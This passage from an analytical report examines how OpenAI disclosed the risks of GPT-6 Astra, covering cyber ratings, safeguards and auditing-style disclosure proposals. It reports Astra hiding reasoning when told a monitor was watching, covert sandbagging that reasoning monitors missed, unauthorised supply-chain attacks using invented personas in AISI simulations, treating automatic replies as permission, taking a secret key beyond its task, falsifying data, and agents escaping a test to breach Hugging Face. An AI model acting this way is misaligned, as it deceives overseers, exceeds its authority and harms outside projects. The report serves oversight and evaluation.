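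Foreign customers also need a plan for losing a model overnight. Andrew Bloster of the software security firm Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders around the world had become wary of relying on AI services that can disappear soon after launch. A hospital abroad that used Fable 5 to check its software would have lost the model on a Friday night, with no way to appeal and no date for its return. As a backup, the hospital could keep a second supplier, preferably in another country, or run a weaker model on its own computers.

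## GPT-6 Astra: telling decision-makers what risk remains

The American government suspended Claude Fable 5 without publishing its evidence, so the model's users could not judge the danger for themselves. Less than three months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can also find and exploit unknown security flaws, and published a long account of its risks. That account includes British test results that are hard to reconcile with one of OpenAI's main claims about the model, but OpenAI left those results out of its launch summary.

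### Four weeks from warning to release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model qualifies for a Critical rating in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when told only the goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave the first warning on 7 August 2026. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model that was not yet under stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary on 18 August. Acting before it was sure gave the company time to strengthen its safeguards, and its wording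 told outsiders how sure it was.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspected contamination and built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra also did well on that test, and used two previously unknown flaws. It also broke into a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

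OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours. Experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical rating therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's own tests.

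OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. It limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, as it had announced two days earlier in *Path to Astra*.

A Critical rating describes what the model can do, not the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI's only published conclusion about that remaining risk is that the safeguards were sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership decided, using an internal report that OpenAI has summarised but not released. Readers therefore cannot tell who accepted the remaining risk or how large they thought it was.

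### The safeguards and their gaps

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and tested it with prompts that other AI models had written to defeat refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the cyber prompts, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because the prompts were designed to beat earlier models. OpenAI also uses a fast classifier to flag conversations about hacking or biology, and a slower model to determine whether to block the answer. Four private firms looked for ways around the whole system and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

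A newer safeguard monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for harm that the model causes on its own initiative, and can pause or end a task. The monitor runs alongside the work, so a harmful action may be over before it intervenes. It also cannot automatically pause requests that come through a programming interface without a lasting identifier. OpenAI disclosed both gaps. The second disclosure is especially useful to customers, who can choose a different way to connect.

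Customers also need to know about false alarms. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards may stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action, but a task sent through the API stops.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

The monitor works best when the model writes down what it is really doing. OpenAI found that Astra does this less than GPT-5.6 Sol, often writing shorter reasoning that omits the evidence a monitor needs. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. In one test, users told models to write their reasoning in a particular way, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6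 Sol 16.1 per cent.

A model that can control its reasoning could use that ability to hide something. OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote far less reasoning, although nobody had asked it to hide anything, and it carried out some successful attacks with no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see its actions caught all of those attacks.

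A model's actions are less informative when the misbehaviour is deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. OpenAI instructed GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading only the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but under 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. This weakens any future safety argument that rests on a model's low scores, including the kind DeepMind made for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

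Some of the evidence is reassuring. Astra hid its reasoning mostly when told to, and OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal long, complicated reasoning inside innocent text. OpenAI also promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is well behaved. It did not say what the limit was, so nobody outside the company can tell when a later model crosses it.

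### Attacks that nobody requested

On 28 September, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker hides malicious code in software that other programs depend on. AISI designed the test after models had attacked real open-source projects. In 122 runs of its own cyber tests, AISI also found 19 cases of agents acting outside the limits, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

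The tester gives Astra a hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts have failed. Internet access appears to be on by accident, but nothing is connected, and other language models write the response to each command. In some runs, Astra wrote malicious code for a project unrelated to the exercise. It invented people to submit the code, made harmless contributions to win trust, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

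Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers that would normally block such activity, so the figures measure model behaviour without that safeguard, not what a customer would see.

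The system card gives different figures from the same institute. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 29.2 per cent may come from a different set of runs or a different definition of an attack. Clear instructions evidently made attacks much rarer but did not eliminate them.

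Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It got an automatic reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. A human supervisor might have refused, so the rate could be lower where people answer such questions, but many customers run agents so that nobody has to answer them.

Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it, which is the main reason to doubt the results. If it attacks only when it rightly believes that nothing is real, the test shows little about how it would treat real systems. But models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their limits. AISI was still studying this question when OpenAI published the card, and later judged it possible that Astra would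 attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

### Two tests that rank the models differently

OpenAI's own test of unauthorised attacks ranked the models in the opposite order. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal cyber test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then reused the hardest tasks from that test and added a *honeypot*, a second, easier target in the surrounding computer system that a model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did.

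Both sets of results can be right. OpenAI's decoy was part of the test's machinery, whereas AISI's targets were other people's projects on what looked like the open internet. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match the honeypot test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned to leave a test's machinery alone without learning the same restraint elsewhere. On this evidence, Astra stays within its limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol in some situations, but not in all.

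OpenAI has broader evidence for its claim. It replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next step. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged case, the user had only asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, but it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

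### Who had the findings before the release

OpenAI almost certainly had some of AISI's results by 3 September, because the system card published that day includes them and its change log records no later addition. It is unknown whether the 29.2 per cent figure existed by then, whether the Safety Advisory Group read the results before recommending release, or whether AISI showed them to British ministers.

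Most readers probably did not see AISI's findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate page published on the same day, lists seven "most important things to know". One is that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, and none mentions the findings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a similar omission in the launch announcement. Socket sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in publicising them, but its description of the card is accurate. OpenAI did not leave all the bad news out of the overview, which reports the loss of monitorability.

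OpenAI also strengthened the card's warnings after the release. On 9 September it added that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. A customer who read the card on the first day would have had to return to the change log to find this.

### What 300 clean runs show

That warning reflects the statistical limit that DeepMind's reviewers described. Suppose a tester runs a model 300 times on tasks that tempt it to overstep, and it never does. If it really fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean test is:

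(1 − p)^300

If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the chance of a clean result is 74 per cent. If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance falls to 4.9 per cent. The tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, because a model with a higher rate would pass the test less than one time in 20. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that.

Suppose that customers start 30,000 similar runs a day. At a rate of 1 per cent, the model would fail 300 times a day, so "no failures in testing" is compatible with anything from zero to about 300 failures a day. The tester would need about 90,000 clean runs to bring the upper limit down to one a day.

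Apollo Research's evaluation of Astra shows how easily a smaller test could miss a real problem. According to the system card, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. A tester who stopped after 300 runs would have had about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no falsification.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs were 30 repetitions of ten scenarios, and the model always behaved the same way in a given scenario, the tester would have only ten independent observations. The upper limit on the share of scenarios that cause a failure would then be 26 per cent, not 1 per cent.

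Even 90,000 independent runs would show only how a model behaves under test conditions, and real use may be safer or more dangerous. OpenAI chose unusually tempting tasks for the honeypot test and switched off its safeguards, so it probably saw GPT-5.6 Sol fail more often than ordinary customers would. But attackers keep looking for requests no tester tried, and customers connect models to tools no tester had. A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples at its highest reasoning setting, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

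OpenAI's replay of employees' tasks comes closer to real use. It produced 34 serious flags, a rate of 0.063 per cent. At that rate, 30,000 tasks a day would produce about 19 serious flags. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent for the various models that had done the original work. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison between the two models is therefore fairly solid. The figure of 19 a day is only a rough guide, because outside customers use the model differently from OpenAI's staff.

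### GPT-6.1 Astra and safety cases before training

OpenAI held back Astra's planned successor. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and OpenAI dropped its planned October release. Punto Informatico's Italian report, *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, instead attributes the decision to a worry that existing protections might not be enough for future models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anyone deciding whether to use that model would want to know which tests GPT-6.1 failed and whether GPT-6.2 passed them.

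OpenAI has also called for safety cases before frontier training runs begin, not only before release. The Hugging Face breach is a good argument for this, because it happened during internal testing, and a disclosure written for customers would have come too late. But before training there is no model to test. An argument from inability, like DeepMind's, would also be weak, since the purpose of training is to add abilities. The case would have to depend mainly on containment, such as how the company isolates the training computers, what its monitors can detect and who can stop the run. The company could also use results from the previous model, provided it stated how much more capable the new one might become before those results no longer applied.

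### "Very low" and "low"

Unlike OpenAI's system card, Anthropic's risk reports end with an overall judgement. Anthropic has rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. The rating for Opus 5.5 indicates more risk, but a busy minister might take both ratings to mean that there is nothing to worry about.

The change is informative if Anthropic used the words the same way both times. A board could ask what made the newer model riskier, and whether any safeguard would bring it back to "very low". But the board couldn't use the words alone to compare the model with another company's, or to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

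Suppose "very low" risk meant a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident costing $100 billion, and "low" risk meant a 1 in 100 chance. The expected loss would be $100 million a year for a very-low-risk model and $1 billion for a low-risk one. A safeguard that removed the whole risk for $300 million a year would be worth buying only for the low-risk model. These figures are invented, but a minister who hears only "low" or "very low" has to guess the figures. The UN's climate panel avoids this problem by defining its terms. It uses "very unlikely" for any probability up to 10 per cent, which would be an alarming level of risk for a catastrophe.

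Describing risk in words can be defended, because nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented accident, and a precise figure can rest on a guess, as the FAA's did for the 737 MAX. A range with reasons would be more honest than a single figure, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year, mostly because we do not know how often the monitor would miss an attack". If a company will not give even a range, its board can still attach an action to each word. For example, managers might be allowed to approve a release rated "very low" but need a board vote for one rated "low".

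### What a disclosure should contain

A decision-maker should get six pieces of information about each important claim. The table lists them for OpenAI's claim about Astra's behaviour, based on what OpenAI and AISI have published.

| Part | Entry for Astra |
|---|---|
| Claim | Astra stays within the limits of its task more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Evidence | No attacks on the honeypots, against 55.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol; 34 serious flags in 54,218 replayed tasks, against 73 |
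| Untested conditions | Real systems that Astra does not suspect of being fake; whether the normal safeguards would stop the attacks in AISI's simulations |
| Dissent | AISI saw more unauthorised attacks than with earlier models; Apollo Research thought its own low rates proved little |
| Validity conditions | The same model and monitor; a minimum share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches (OpenAI has published none) |
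| Who accepted the risk | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group; no individual named |

AISI set a good example for the third row in December, when it reported that Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that limit the result. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and one standard Windows protection was off. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access than AISI intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. By the same reasoning as for a clean test, Astra's 11 successes show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that it succeeds at least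 76 per cent of the time.

An *audit card*, a short form that accompanies a test, extends the evidence row by recording who did the test, what they examined, how they worked, what access they had, what protected the test from interference and who reviewed the result. A card for Apollo's work would show that it had three days with a nearly final version of Astra, and fast access to the model's visible reasoning for only two of them. Readers could then see why Apollo's conclusion was so cautious.

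Managers have more reason to leave the dissent row blank than any other. Many companies address this problem with *internal audit*, a department that checks the company's own work and reports to the board as well as to management. If managers accept a risk that the head of internal audit considers too high, and discussion doesn't resolve it, the auditor takes the matter to the board. An AI company could give its head of safety testing the same duty. For Astra, that person could have shown the directors the honeypot results and AISI's simulations on one page. The auditor's independence is limited because the company still pays their salary, but the directors would at least learn of the disagreement.

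Financial auditors also have a standard way to grade their conclusions. They choose between four opinions, and each could apply to a claim about Astra:

- An *unqualified* opinion means that the auditor found no important problem. An auditor might give one to the claim that Astra is better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI, Irregular and AISI all found this.
- A *qualified* opinion accepts the claim except for a stated problem. The claim in the table might earn one, with AISI's simulations as the exception.
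- An *adverse* opinion rejects the claim. An auditor would have to reject a claim that Astra, without its safeguards, never attacks outsiders in a simulation.
- A *disclaimer* means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to give an opinion. That would suit a claim that the monitor would catch Astra if it deliberately failed a test of its own accord, since OpenAI's tests covered only failures it had ordered.

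The disclaimer is the most valuable addition because it distinguishes "low risk" from "we could not find out". A board can go ahead if the risk is low, but after a disclaimer it should pay for more tests or restrict the model until it has them. The grades would need agreed standards, though. Accountants can check a company's books against detailed rules, while AI auditors would have to decide for themselves how serious an exception must be before a qualified opinion becomes an adverse one.

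### What to keep secret, and from whom

Withholding some details protects the public. OpenAI did not name the browser or the operating system that Astra broke into, because their makers might not have repaired the flaws yet. It also kept the more sensitive details of its safeguards in the internal report. Publishing the exact requests that get past a classifier would help attackers more than anyone else.

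Secrecy about the size of a risk is harder to defend. An attacker gains little from learning that a company's leaders put the chance of severe harm at 1 in 1,000, or that two of its advisers disagreed. A company that fears lawsuits or bad publicity has a reason to keep the estimate from the public, but not from a regulator. If a detail is dangerous to reveal, the company can set a date for publishing it, such as 30 days after the repair.

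A regulator needs the most information because it may have to overrule the company. Before the release, it should get the full safeguards report, the transcripts behind the main results and enough time to repeat some of the tests. AISI had too little time to test how well monitors could follow Astra during long tasks, when customers would rely on the monitors most. The board needs far less documentation, but it should see how low or high the risk could be, hear the dissenting views and have a real choice between releasing, restricting and waiting.

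Customers need facts about their own set-up. A company whose agents receive automatic replies to requests for permission should know that Astra has treated such replies as approval. The company could have a person answer the requests instead, or state in every task that the internet is out of bounds. That instruction cut the rate of attacks in AISI's simulations from 12 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Customers also need a warning when a finding changes, since few will reread a system card every week.

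The most useful disclosure for the public is often advice. After the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet and to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Readers could act on this advice without understanding the test. The centre added that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

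The British prime minister received the Zero Energy findings before AISI published them, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. By then OpenAI had been selling the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for about two weeks. TRT Haber also reports that the model solved the test in 5 hours and 18 minutes for $50. That was presumably the fastest run, because Help Net Security reported that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A minister planning for the worst attacker might want the figures for the fastest run, while one estimating how many attacks to expect would need the median.
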